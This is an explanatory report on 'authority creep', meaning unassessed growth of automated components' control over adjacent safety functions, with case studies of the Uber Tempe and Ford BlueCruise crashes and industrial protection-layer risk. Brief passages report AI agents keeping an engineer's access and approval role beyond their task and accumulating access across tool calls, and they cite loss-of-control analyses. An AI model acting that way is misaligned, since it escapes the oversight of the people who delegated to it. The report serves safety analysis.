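# Authority creep: how narrow AI subsystems gain control over adjacent safety functions

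## What authority is in a safety system and how it can spread

Authority creep happens when a component gains more control over a safety function and nobody assesses the increase. The component may be a trained model, ordinary software or a mixture of both. Engineers approve it for a bounded task, such as keeping a car in its lane or sorting alarms by urgency. Later it also determines whether a neighbouring protection works, for example whether the brakes go on, a plant shuts down or a second person really checks a change. This often happens without any malfunction. The subject spans safety engineering, computer security and the study of how people use automation, and some of its best-documented cases involve only conventional software.

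A driving aid can affect a function it does not control. The Federal Highway Administration's *Driver Adaptation to Vehicle Automation* (2022) describes an experiment in which 48 licensed drivers each completed four sessions in a simulator. One group had a lane-keeping aid, which shook the seat when the car neared the edge of the lane and steered it gently back if it crossed the line. Another had cruise control that maintained speed and following distance, a third had both aids, and a fourth had neither. In the first and last sessions, a deer ran out or a barrel rolled across the road. Drivers with only the lane-keeping aid were less likely to brake than the other drivers (p = 0.030), although the aid controlled steering and not braking.

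This is a modest result. Each group had about a dozen drivers, most drivers in every group hit the obstacle, and those with both aids showed no such drop. The gap was also present in the first session, so it is not evidence of an effect that grows with use. The researchers say they do not know what caused it. They view driver aids favourably overall, because the aids made driving steadier and drivers with the cruise control spent more time looking at the road. The case is useful here only because the same driver used both the lane-keeping aid and the brakes.

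The wider evidence concerns more capable systems, which control both steering and speed. The Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) reviews 59 studies. It reports that drivers' trust generally rose with familiarity and that they paid less attention than in manual driving. Findings on how engaged they stayed were mixed.

### Command authority and effective authority

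A safety function is an action or check meant to prevent or limit harm, such as emergency braking, a plant shutdown, a backup or a two-person sign-off. The EU's AI Act, as it stood in 2024, used this idea to define a "safety component", but *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) objects that in a self-driving car virtually every part that matters for safety also matters for the car running at all. It is easier to start from the function than from the part. An adjacent function is a safety function outside a component's assessed task that shares an actuator, data, credentials or a human decision-maker with that task. Emergency braking is adjacent to lane keeping because the same driver supervises both.

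Command authority is what a component can make happen directly. Four items describe it, and the automatic wheel brake of an airliner, an example that Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, work through at length, has a value for each:

- Actuators or tools: the wheel brakes.
- Range: the amount of braking the unit can command.
- Conditions: a landing or a rejected take-off, with the system armed by the crew.
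- Priority: the crew can disable the unit and brake by hand.

Changing any of the four items changes the authority. The same brakes at the same pressure become dangerous if the unit can apply them during a normal take-off. A software agent's authority can be described in the same way, with programs, files and accounts as its tools. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) similarly divides authority in research teams into separate permissions to propose, execute, approve and stop.

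Effective authority is about what happens in the end, whoever is formally in charge. It is a conditional probability:

effective authority = P(outcome follows the component's output | the output is wrong)

The condition matters, because a careful reviewer and a careless one both go along with a correct output. Only the errors tell them apart.

In a hypothetical hospital ward, software labels 1,000 alarms a month as "urgent" or "can wait". It can only display the label on a screen, and a nurse decides what to do. Twenty labels a month are wrong. In the first month the nurse catches sixteen of them, so the outcome follows the wrong label in four cases out of twenty, and effective authority is 0.2. A year later the unchanged software still makes twenty errors a month, but the nurse catches only five. Effective authority has risen to 0.75, while command authority has not changed.

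If the nurse accepts every correct label, overall agreement with the software rises only from 98.4% to 99.5%, a change few managers would notice on a dashboard. A better model may not help. If an update halves the errors to ten a month but the nurse still accepts 75% of wrong labels, seven or eight errors reach the patient each month, compared with four at the start.

*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies a distinction that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew in 1997 between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls information and initiative. Software that draws up the list of options can acquire real authority while managers keep formal authority. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) argues that a system's influence in an organisation can grow with no change in its technical capabilities. A human signature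 at the end of the process is weak evidence that this hasn't happened. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* treats human approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and genuinely override the recommendation.

Effective authority is hard to measure in practice because someone has to know which outputs were wrong. In live operation, errors often come to light only after an accident, if at all, so an organisation that wants to measure effective authority may have to plant errors and count how many get through. The definition also fits the lane-keeping aid awkwardly because the aid gave no output about braking. Its silence would have to count as an output, on the theory that drivers took it to mean the road was safe, but the experiment cannot show whether they did.

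### Accidents in which no part has failed

This report uses three terms from safety engineering. A hazard analysis is a systematic search for system states that could lead to harm and for their possible causes. An integrity level is a grade for how dependable a safety function must be, and it rises with the amount of risk the function must remove. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four such levels. A safety case is a documented argument in which evidence and reasoning support each safety claim, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes it.

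All of these refer to a stated function in a stated setting. If the component's role changes, the paperwork still describes the old system. Such a change is harder to spot in a learned component, because data specify what it should do. No data set covers every possible input, as the National Academies point out, so the limits of the assessed task are unclear from the start.

Many older forms of hazard analysis divide a system into components, estimate how often each one fails and combine the results. Systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, starts from the observation that accidents also happen when every part meets its specification. Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with a rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' motion triggered the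 devices, and the boats could not unload until enough tow trucks arrived.

In another of their examples, an airliner's software blocked the thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft after touchdown, unless it detected that the plane was on the ground. On a very wet runway, the wheels hydroplaned and the software did not detect the landing. The pilots could not use the reversers, and the aircraft ran off the end. A protection against one hazard could block the protection against another. This was conventional software, and it was not a case of authority creep because the block was part of the design, but it shows how authority over an adjacent function can lead to an accident.

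To find such problems, an STPA analyst first names the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws a control structure. Controllers, which may be people, software or whole organisations, sit above the processes they control. Downward arrows show control actions, or commands, and upward arrows show the feedback each controller uses to build its model of the process below. Higher positions in the diagram represent greater authority, though the handbook warns that a control structure "does not assume obedience". For each control action, the analyst asks when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early, too late or out of order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, the analyst works out how each of these cases could arise.

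The diagram alone can reveal problems, such as two controllers that might send conflicting commands to the same brake with no arbitration rule to decide which one it obeys. The downward arrows show command authority. Effective authority is harder to see because much of it travels upward. The software on the imaginary ward commands nobody and appears in the diagram as a source of feedback to the nurse. Leveson and Thomas strictly separate this kind of influence from control. A pilot who declares an emergency obliges air traffic control to respond, but does not control it. An analyst who looked only at the list of commands would therefore miss the ward software. The last step of STPA, which covers wrong or misleading feedback, should catch it.

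Researchers have begun to apply the method to AI. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a system may reach a hazardous state even when each AI in it works exactly as its developers trained it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses STPA and two related methods to study coding agents inside a generic AI company, reconstructed from public documents. It found that code reviewers check each change separately, while nobody in the published record is assigned to monitor the combined effect of the changes. It also found a named controller with the power to widen a model's deployment, but none with the power to narrow it. If real companies work this way, authority can only increase, though Carlucci and colleagues caution that the public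 record cannot settle whether they do.

STPA depends heavily on judgement, so different analysts may draw different structures and find different hazards. It also gives no probabilities. The handbook's claim that STPA found everything the older methods found, and more, comes from the method's proponents. STPA still has one clear advantage for studying authority creep, because analysts using fault trees and related methods look for a triggering event, and a gradual loss of control may not have one.

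### Integration, updates and habit

Authority spreads in three main ways. The first is integration, when someone connects a component to another system and a score that used to appear on a screen now opens a valve or releases a payment. The second is updates, when a new version of the component has more range, more tools or looser conditions. The third is habit, when the people around the component stop checking it.

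*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly separates changes to an agent, through a new model, prompt, tool or configuration, from cases where its authority becomes inappropriate even though the agent has not changed. Integration and updates mostly enlarge command authority and normally leave some trace in a wiring diagram, a permissions file or a version number. Habit enlarges effective authority and is the hardest of the three to regulate because it may leave no trace.

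In practice the routes combine. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an agent that kept an engineer's access, and the engineer's place in an approval process, when it moved on to later work. The process required a second person and formally had one, but that person no longer made the decision. The agent gained this role through a technical connection and kept it because people weren't paying attention.

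### Planned extension, function creep and the terms other fields use

Components often gain authority for good reasons and with proper checks. *ARC* (2026), a governance scheme for robots, separates capability from permission, so a robot that can run a warehouse by itself is not automatically allowed the same autonomy in a care home. A robot earns a higher level of autonomy through more supervised hours, fewer human interventions and more dependable fallback behaviour.

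The robot at the end of that process may have as much authority as one that acquired it by accident. The difference is whether anyone assessed the increase. Authority creep is therefore not the same as too much authority, and it is not necessarily harmful. An unassessed increase may even make a system safer, though nobody could know that without assessing it. Some cases are mixed. For example, a manufacturer may assess a new command very carefully but never ask how much operators will come to rely on it. Under the definition used here, that is a planned extension of command authority and a creep of effective authority.

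Function creep, a term from the study of surveillance and privacy, is the use of data or a system for purposes beyond the original one, as when police search records that a road-toll camera made for billing. It raises concerns about consent and the purpose of the data. It differs from authority creep because it can happen even if the camera has no influence over a safety function.

"Authority creep" is not a standard term. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) uses it more narrowly, for a chain of approved steps that alters the input to the rule determining who must decide. In the paper's example, an insurer sends any application with three or more material exceptions to a human. Software flags four exceptions in one application. Later steps reconcile an address, match a loss to an earlier claim and dismiss a discrepancy in floor area as immaterial, so the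 router receives a count of one. Each step stays within its remit, but together they take the decision away from the human. The example is weaker than it looks, because the paper exempts plain corrections of error. If the address and the duplicate loss were plain corrections, the true count was two and the router was right not to involve a human. The mechanism is still real, and it is one form of the integration route.

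Security researchers use several related terms. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* uses "overextension of delegated authority" for cases where a permission given for one purpose gradually extends to others, and counts 44 instances among 695. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists "capability creep", in which an agent accumulates access over a series of tool calls, and "semantic privilege escalation", in which each call is permitted but their combined effect is not. The survey treats capability creep as a form of attack, whereas nobody in the insurance example intends harm. An older term, "privilege creep", refers to access rights that remain after they are no longer needed.

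Process-industry engineers frame the problem as one of independence between protection layers, the separate safeguards against a single hazard. *SoK* (2026) describes a widening gap between nominal and effective control in critical infrastructure. Human-factors researchers discuss automation bias and complacency, and how a person moves from "in" the loop to "on" it and then "out" of it, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) puts it. None of these terms covers every case. An audit of access rights would find nothing wrong on the imaginary ward, where the software never had significant rights, and a study of the nurse's attention would not help explain the thrust reverser case, because those pilots knew exactly what they wanted the aircraft to do.

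## Driving automation and the emergency brakes

A modern car has one set of wheel brakes and several controllers that can apply them. In a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, the driver brakes with the pedal, and adaptive cruise control brakes to keep the car's distance from slower traffic. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) acts when the driver does not respond to a hazard ahead, and adds force when the driver presses the pedal too lightly. A camera system that monitors the driver's eyes can also slow the car if the driver ignores its warnings. This description comes from *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them.

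With so many controllers on one set of brakes, the car needs an arbitration rule. One option is to apply the strongest braking that any controller commands. This guards against missed hazards, but it lets a single controller stop the car on a false alarm. It also overrides a controller that is correctly holding off the brakes. For example, a system steering round an obstacle may need most of the tyres' grip for the turn, and braking hard then can spoil the manoeuvre.

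Designers can instead rank the controllers. The driver usually comes first. In the Mach-E, for example, steering or pressing the accelerator can override AEB. Two automatic controllers are harder to rank, because neither is always right. The system also needs to notify the controller that was overridden. If that controller planned the next few seconds for a car moving at 40 mph, its plan is wrong once the other controller has slowed the car to 25 mph.

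None of these questions arises if only one automatic controller works at a time. Uber used this approach in its self-driving test cars, one of which killed a pedestrian in 2018.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had converted into a self-driving test car hit a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. She died at the scene. The main account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Volvo had equipped the car with collision warning and automatic emergency braking (AEB), which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both worked when a person was driving but switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was in control.

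Volvo and Uber gave investigators two reasons for switching off Volvo's AEB. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and the car's brake module was not designed to prioritize between commands from Volvo's AEB and Uber's system. Switching off Volvo's system was therefore a crude arbitration rule that always gave Uber's computer priority.

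Uber's system had sole automatic control of the brakes but could use them only within narrow limits. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, the system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision needed a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³. Jerk is the rate at which deceleration builds up, so at 5 m/s³ the brakes take 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s².

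In an emergency, the system first held back braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. During that second, it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the human operator had a chance to take over. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the hazard remained, the system calculated whether braking within the two limits would prevent the collision. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

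The car's records show how these rules played out:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Radar detects her, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Treated as static |
| 4.2 to 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static at first, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Alternates between the same two predictions |
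| 2.6 to 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static at first, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; system plans to steer round to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the path; steering plan no longer works; suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds; system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator turns the wheel, which disengages the system |

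The car slowed slightly in the last seconds for a right turn on its route, not in response to the pedestrian.

The sensors detected her early enough, about 350 feet away. But each time the classification changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was moving steadily across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that bicycles would follow their lane. Its design also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

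The last safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Each car had carried a second person until autumn 2017, when Uber removed that role after a tablet had made it easier to log events.

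### How fast the car would have hit her under other limits

When the suppression began, the car was about 22.3 m from the point of impact, based on its recorded speeds over the last 1.2 seconds. Stopping within that distance from 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s) takes a steady deceleration of v²/2d, or 8.4 m/s². Tempe police calculated that the car could manage 0.92 g on that road, about 9.0 m/s². The brakes were therefore nominally strong enough to stop the car in time, but Uber's 7 m/s² limit ruled out braking that hard. As a result, the system classed the collision as one it could not prevent and did not brake hard.

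The jerk limit mattered even more. If braking starts from zero and builds up at a constant jerk j, then after t seconds:

speed = v₀ − jt²/2

distance covered = v₀t − jt³/6

Once the deceleration reaches its cap a, the impact speed v satisfies v² = v₁² − 2ad, where v₁ is the speed when the cap is reached and d is the remaining distance.

With a jerk limit of 5 m/s³, the car covers the 22.3 m in 1.23 seconds, before the brakes reach the 7 m/s² cap, and hits her at 15.5 m/s. After the crash, Uber raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. With that limit, the brakes reach the cap in 0.35 seconds and the car hits her at 10.4 m/s.

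| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| No suppression, old jerk limit, 7 m/s² cap | 35 mph |
| No suppression, new jerk limit, 7 m/s² cap | 23 mph |
| No suppression, new jerk limit, full 9.0 m/s² | 16 mph |

These figures assume the brakes follow commands perfectly and that Uber kept the 7 m/s² cap after the crash, since the NTSB mentions no change to it. They also assume the pedestrian is still in the way. In the 23 mph case, the car arrives only a quarter of a second later than it really did, enough time for her to walk about a third of a metre. If braking starts from the 1.2 m/s² the car was already using to slow for its turn, the 35 mph figure drops to about 30 mph and the 23 mph figure to about 22 mph.

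Removing the one-second wait, the focus of public discussion of the crash, would alone have reduced the impact speed by only about 4 mph, or 9 mph on the more generous assumption. Raising the jerk limit alone would have made almost no difference, because only 0.2 seconds remained before impact when the wait ended. Uber had to change both to reduce the impact speed substantially. At 23 mph, the car would have had a little over a third of the kinetic energy it had at 39 mph.

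### What Volvo's brakes might have done

Volvo simulated how its own system would have handled the crash, running 20 versions with different walking speeds and angles for the pedestrian. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and automatic emergency braking (AEB) started 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 versions the car slowed enough for her to get across, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

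A manufacturer's simulation of its own product should be treated with some caution, especially since this one assumed that the sensors worked ideally. The car was also travelling slightly above 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system could avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians. However, a test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, provides some independent support. Thatcham drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the same speed towards a moving dummy with a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded only that Volvo's system might have prevented the crash or at least reduced its severity. It added that in some respects Uber's system was worse at avoiding collisions than the Volvo system it replaced.

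Volvo's simulation also shows why the two systems needed an arbitration rule. Volvo's AEB would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. A tenth of a second earlier, Uber's system had planned to steer round the pedestrian to the right, the direction she was walking in. With both systems on, one computer would have commanded emergency braking while the other commanded a swerve into her path. The AEB should have had priority in this case, but not in one where it gave a false alarm and a lorry was close behind.

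Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, nine months after the crash, having addressed both original objections. It had moved its radars to another frequency, so Volvo's warning and AEB could stay on while Uber's system drove. It had also worked with Volvo on a priority rule for when both systems command braking. The NTSB says that which system takes priority depends on the circumstances, but it does not specify them, so outsiders cannot judge whether the rule is a good one. Still, the speed of the fix suggests that the two systems were never fundamentally incompatible.

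Uber also phased out action suppression and let the system brake hard even when it could no longer prevent a collision. The software now kept an object's history when its classification changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber also put a second person back in the car. When Uber replayed the sensor data from Tempe through the new software, the software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time to avoid her. In Uber's own simulation, better perception would have made the limits on emergency braking irrelevant that night.

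Tempe is a case of authority creep through integration, although the takeover of emergency braking was deliberate. Uber's engineers knew that their system disabled Volvo's, but they did not adequately assess the result. The NTSB found that Uber had removed a layer of protection without replacing all of its capabilities.

Developers of self-driving systems rely on machine learning, as the NTSB notes, but the rules that governed the brakes in Tempe were fixed numbers and conditions. Uber's engineers used these rules to filter the system's commands because they did not trust its perception enough to let it brake hard immediately. That reason makes the rules relevant to learned components. A design that relies more on such a filter also has a greater need for a separate braking system that works without one.

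### The BlueCruise crashes

BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving aid, combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering, and the driver has to keep watching the road. In early 2024, two Mach-Es using it ran into stationary vehicles at night, eight days apart. In San Antonio, Texas, the car hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane of a motorway, and the Honda's driver died. In Philadelphia, the car hit a Hyundai stopped behind a broken-down Toyota, and both of those drivers died. The Fords were travelling at 74.7 and 72.4 mph, and neither braked.

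Unlike Uber's system in Tempe, BlueCruise did not disable the emergency brakes. The NTSB recovered data showing that AEB was switched on in both BlueCruise cars, but neither vehicle requested emergency braking. The claim that BlueCruise disabled AEB is sometimes made, and it may come from two features of the design. Drivers can turn AEB off after starting the car and still use BlueCruise, though AEB comes back on at the next start. Separately, the cruise control inside BlueCruise does not slow for stationary vehicles when the car is going faster than 65 mph. Ford chose that limit for cruise control, and it does not apply to AEB.

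Records from the Philadelphia crash show why AEB did not activate. The Mach-E combined signals from its camera and radar and gave each detected object a confidence level from 0 to 5, and AEB required a 5. Two seconds before impact, the system was tracking a moving car, probably one that had just swerved around the stopped vehicles. It registered the stationary Hyundai only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0, and the camera never identified a threat. The system requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help even if the driver received it. Less is known about the San Antonio crash because the module that should have stored this information recorded nothing, perhaps because it lost power in the crash.

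The owner's manual said that AEB could detect vehicles, moving or stationary, up to the car's top speed. It warned about unlit vehicles at night but did not mention any particular difficulty with stationary ones. Ford told investigators that it would not expect this generation of AEB to react to a stationary vehicle in conditions like these, at high speed and in the dark. The NTSB agreed that both crashes were probably beyond the system's capabilities.

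Tests at the time gave little information about such speeds. The US government's rating programme and the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety both tested AEB against a stopped car at up to 25 mph. The European programme tested at up to about 50 mph. BlueCruise allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph and could be used at up to 113 mph with hands on the wheel. Ford's system could therefore keep a car for hours at speeds where nobody had shown that the car's emergency brakes would work for a stopped vehicle.

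Unlike the system in the Tempe crash, BlueCruise had not taken control of the emergency brakes. Above 65 mph, its cruise control relied on automatic emergency braking (AEB) and the driver to respond to stationary vehicles. AEB used the same kinds of sensor data and struggled in the same conditions, so the driver was the remaining safeguard. In San Antonio, the driver was looking mostly at the navigation screen, and in Philadelphia, the driver had been drinking and was probably using her phone. The NTSB gave the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes and attributed it partly to over-reliance on the automation.

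The driver-monitoring system detected little of this in the final seconds. It issued an alert after a driver had looked away for five seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. The San Antonio driver had received two alerts in the last half-minute, yet the system classified him as attentive in the last five seconds. In Philadelphia, the driver seems to have held her phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators tried this in a similar car, the system classified a person looking at the phone as looking through the windscreen.

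Speed made the Philadelphia crash worse. The car was going about 27 mph over the 45 mph limit in the roadworks. Ford offers cruise control that reads speed limits and adjusts to them, but BlueCruise did not require it, and drivers could set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph. The NTSB inferred that this feature was off, because even its highest setting would have held the car to 65 mph. The agency concluded that at 45 mph, the warning and AEB would have been more likely to alert the driver sooner or reduce the severity of the crash.

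### The case for suppressing false alarms

Ford and Uber both limited automatic braking because they reasonably feared false alarms. Radar measures the speed of moving objects well, but it easily mistakes a bridge, an overhead sign or a barrier for a stopped car. Such objects are far more common than cars stopped in a motorway lane. Suppose, for illustration, that a car passes 10,000 harmless stationary objects for every stopped vehicle in its lane. A detector that is wrong about one in 1,000 of those objects will brake unnecessarily ten times for each real emergency.

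Unnecessary braking on a motorway can cause a crash. Ford cited the effect of sudden, unexplained braking on surrounding traffic, and said that errors become more likely at the long distances that matter at high speed. It considered its approach consistent with the rest of the industry. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB does not say that false alarms caused any of these collisions, but they show that drivers behind a test car often fail to stop.

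The NTSB accepted part of this argument, saying that briefly suppressing an action may be reasonable in a system still under development. It objected to combining the delay with not braking when the system could no longer avoid a collision. False alarms are a much weaker justification for not braking in that case, since the delay was there to filter them out. In Tempe, the hazard had passed the one-second check and the car still did not brake hard.

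Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the suppression. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because by then Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. It also improved its perception software at the same time, so the result does not show the effect of removing the suppression alone.

One precaution is to warn at a lower level of confidence than braking requires, as Ford's system did, since a false warning does less harm than false braking. But in a simulator experiment that the NTSB cites, drivers who had just looked away from the road took an average of 1.5 to 2 seconds to respond to a hazard, depending on how long they had looked away. An alert at the start of Uber's suppression, 1.2 seconds before impact, would probably have come too late for the operator to brake.

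A US standard will require better AEB on most new cars from September 2029. The system must avoid stationary vehicles at speeds up to 62 mph, both by day and in the dark, and activate at up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculated the possible effect on a crash like the one in San Antonio. Assuming a deceleration of 1 g, a car doing 62 mph must start braking about 146 feet away to stop in time. A car doing 74 mph that starts braking at the same point would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. In one study of rear-end collisions, the risk of serious or fatal injury was about 76% at 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph. However, the benefit depends on when the brakes come on, and the standard sets no minimum speed reduction above 62 mph.

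### The recommendations and Ford's reply

The NTSB recommended that Ford change BlueCruise in new vehicles so that it requires AEB to be on. It also asked Ford to reduce the margin by which drivers can exceed the speed limit, taking account of traffic, the road and what the system can handle. It wanted Ford to improve driver monitoring so that the system adds up repeated short glances away and distinguishes looking at a phone from looking at the road. The NTSB asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines that would require all manufacturers to use AEB, speed assistance and driver monitoring together, and would set maximum speeds for driving aids based on what the whole system can do.

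Ford said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration", KVIA, a Texas television station, reported. The company says that BlueCruise is not fully autonomous and that it monitors drivers to make sure they pay attention, according to the newspaper Newsday. Both statements describe the design accurately, but the claim about monitoring is a weak defence in these two cases, given what the monitoring system recorded.

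Requiring AEB to stay on would not have changed either crash, because it was already on. The argument for the rule is that other drivers might switch it off just when they are paying less attention. The Philadelphia crash more directly supports a tighter speed margin. Ford's cars had performed well in European tests against stopped vehicles at up to about 50 mph, so a car held close to the 45 mph limit would have been going at a speed where its emergency brakes had worked in tests.

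## Process optimisers and industrial protection layers

In the BlueCruise crashes, the cruise control and the emergency brakes had the same weaknesses. Engineers in the chemical, oil and gas industries try to prevent such overlaps by requiring the protection layers between a disturbance and an accident to be independent. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) defines a layer as independent only if it can stop the accident regardless of what caused the disturbance and what the other layers do. An AI optimiser, a program that searches for cheaper or more productive ways to run a plant, can undermine this independence even if it never sends commands to a safeguard.

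Consider a vessel that would burst if its pressure rose too far. A typical plant protects it in four ways:

- Basic process control: the control system measures the pressure and adjusts a valve to hold it at a target value, the setpoint.
- Alarm and operator response: above a certain pressure an alarm sounds, and an operator has to find the cause and act.
- Safety instrumented system: at a higher pressure, separate sensors, a separate computer and separate valves shut the process down.
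- Physical relief: a mechanical valve opens and lets the pressure out.

Engineers commonly check such arrangements with layer of protection analysis, or LOPA. They estimate how often a disturbance will occur and multiply that by the probability that each layer fails. The result is accurate to about a factor of ten, according to *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026). The paper, co-written by two principal authors of the first LOPA textbook, calls independence between layers the method's most important rule. If the layers depend on each other, LOPA no longer applies and the plant needs a more detailed analysis.

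Plants do break the rule, usually by accident. Bridges and colleagues describe companies that counted one shutdown system, with two sensors and two valves, as two systems. This lowered the calculated risk, but both halves still relied on the same computer. A work team can also be a shared part, so an analyst may count each team only once per scenario. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, explains that Britain's safety regulator gives no credit for an alarm response that relies on the control system's own sensor and alarm display, or for an operator who has other demands on their time.

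### How an optimiser reaches the other layers

Safety margins cost money, so running a plant close to its limits is often cheapest. Suppose an optimiser is allowed to change only the pressure setpoint, and raises it from 70% to 85% of the alarm value. Small disturbances that used to die away now set off the alarm, and some trigger a shutdown. Nobody has altered the shutdown system, but it faces more demands, meaning occasions when it has to act.

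A learned optimiser's predictions may also be least reliable for the settings it is most likely to try. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in trials on the cooling systems of large buildings, the models often failed to account for the effect of the controller's actions. The old controller had used nearly the same settings throughout the training data, so a model could predict the results well without learning what other settings would do. Ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal this problem, so the researchers had to write special tests to detect it.

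A process optimiser can also gain control over a safety function through alarms. If the same model chooses setpoints and ranks alarms, one mistake can affect both. A model that wrongly predicts that a high temperature is harmless will choose that temperature and also rank the resulting alarm lower. The operator can still respond but has less reason to, like the nurse on the imaginary ward.

Shared sensors create a less visible problem. During the cooling trials, temperature sensors drifted until someone recalibrated them, and the software learned to compensate for some of the error, which helped save energy. In a chemical plant, however, an alarm using the same sensor would still rely on the uncorrected reading, and the people who could fix the fault might not notice it because the process was running smoothly. Luo and colleagues report no such incident, and the risk is an inference from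 what the software could do.

Finally, an optimiser can feed maintenance decisions. A shutdown valve may sit unused for years, so a test is often the only way to find out that it has jammed. Chambers gives the standard approximation for its average probability of failing when needed:

probability of failure = λT/2

Here λ is the yearly rate of dangerous failures that nobody notices until a test, and T is the time between tests in years. The formula divides by two because a valve that jams at a random moment stays jammed for half the interval on average. With λ at 0.02 and a test every year, the probability is 0.01. If managers stretch the interval to two years because a model rates the valve as healthy, the probability doubles to 0.02, unless the model can detect a jammed valve between tests.

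Even a relief valve depends on such work. Bridges and colleagues cite studies in which relief valves failed to open 0.1% to 2% of the time, while about 1% to 4% of the time staff had blocked the relief path by leaving a nearby isolating valve closed.

### A worked risk calculation

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A disturbance that could lead to an accident occurs once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. The alarm layer, including the operator's response, fails 1 time in 10, and the shutdown layer fails 1 time in 100. The hazard is one that no relief valve can stop, such as an overflowing tank. If the layers are independent:

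0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year

That is one accident in 10,000 years. The inputs are realistic for an ordinary control system. According to Chambers, under the process-industry standard IEC 61511, a plant cannot assume that such a system causes dangerous failures less often than about 0.09 times a year, or that it reduces a risk by more than about a factor of ten.

Now the plant adds an optimiser that can cause the disturbance and corrupt the alarm. An analyst can no longer rely on the alarm, and the cautious assumption is that it fails every time. The table adds further changes one at a time.

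| Situation | Disturbances a year | Alarm fails | Shutdown fails | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent layers | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Optimiser can cause the event and corrupt the alarm | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| It also runs the plant closer to its limits | 0.5 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Managers also double the test interval | 0.5 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The risk is 50 times higher in the third row and 100 times higher in the fourth, even though the optimiser never sends a command to the shutdown system. The fourth-row figure is somewhat too high, because a real demand also reveals a jammed valve, and here demands arrive about as often as tests.

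The jump from 0.0001 to 0.001 comes from common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats two or more things that the calculation treated as separate. A technician who miscalibrates every sensor in the same way is a conventional example. An optimiser need not corrupt the alarm every time to matter. If c is the share of disturbances in which the same fault also disables the alarm, then:

accidents a year = 0.1 × [c + (1 − c) × 0.1] × 0.01

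Even if c is only 0.2, the result is 0.00028, nearly three times the original figure. The plant's engineers would need good evidence that c is well below 0.1 before they could ignore the overlap, and such evidence is hard to collect for events that happen once in ten years.

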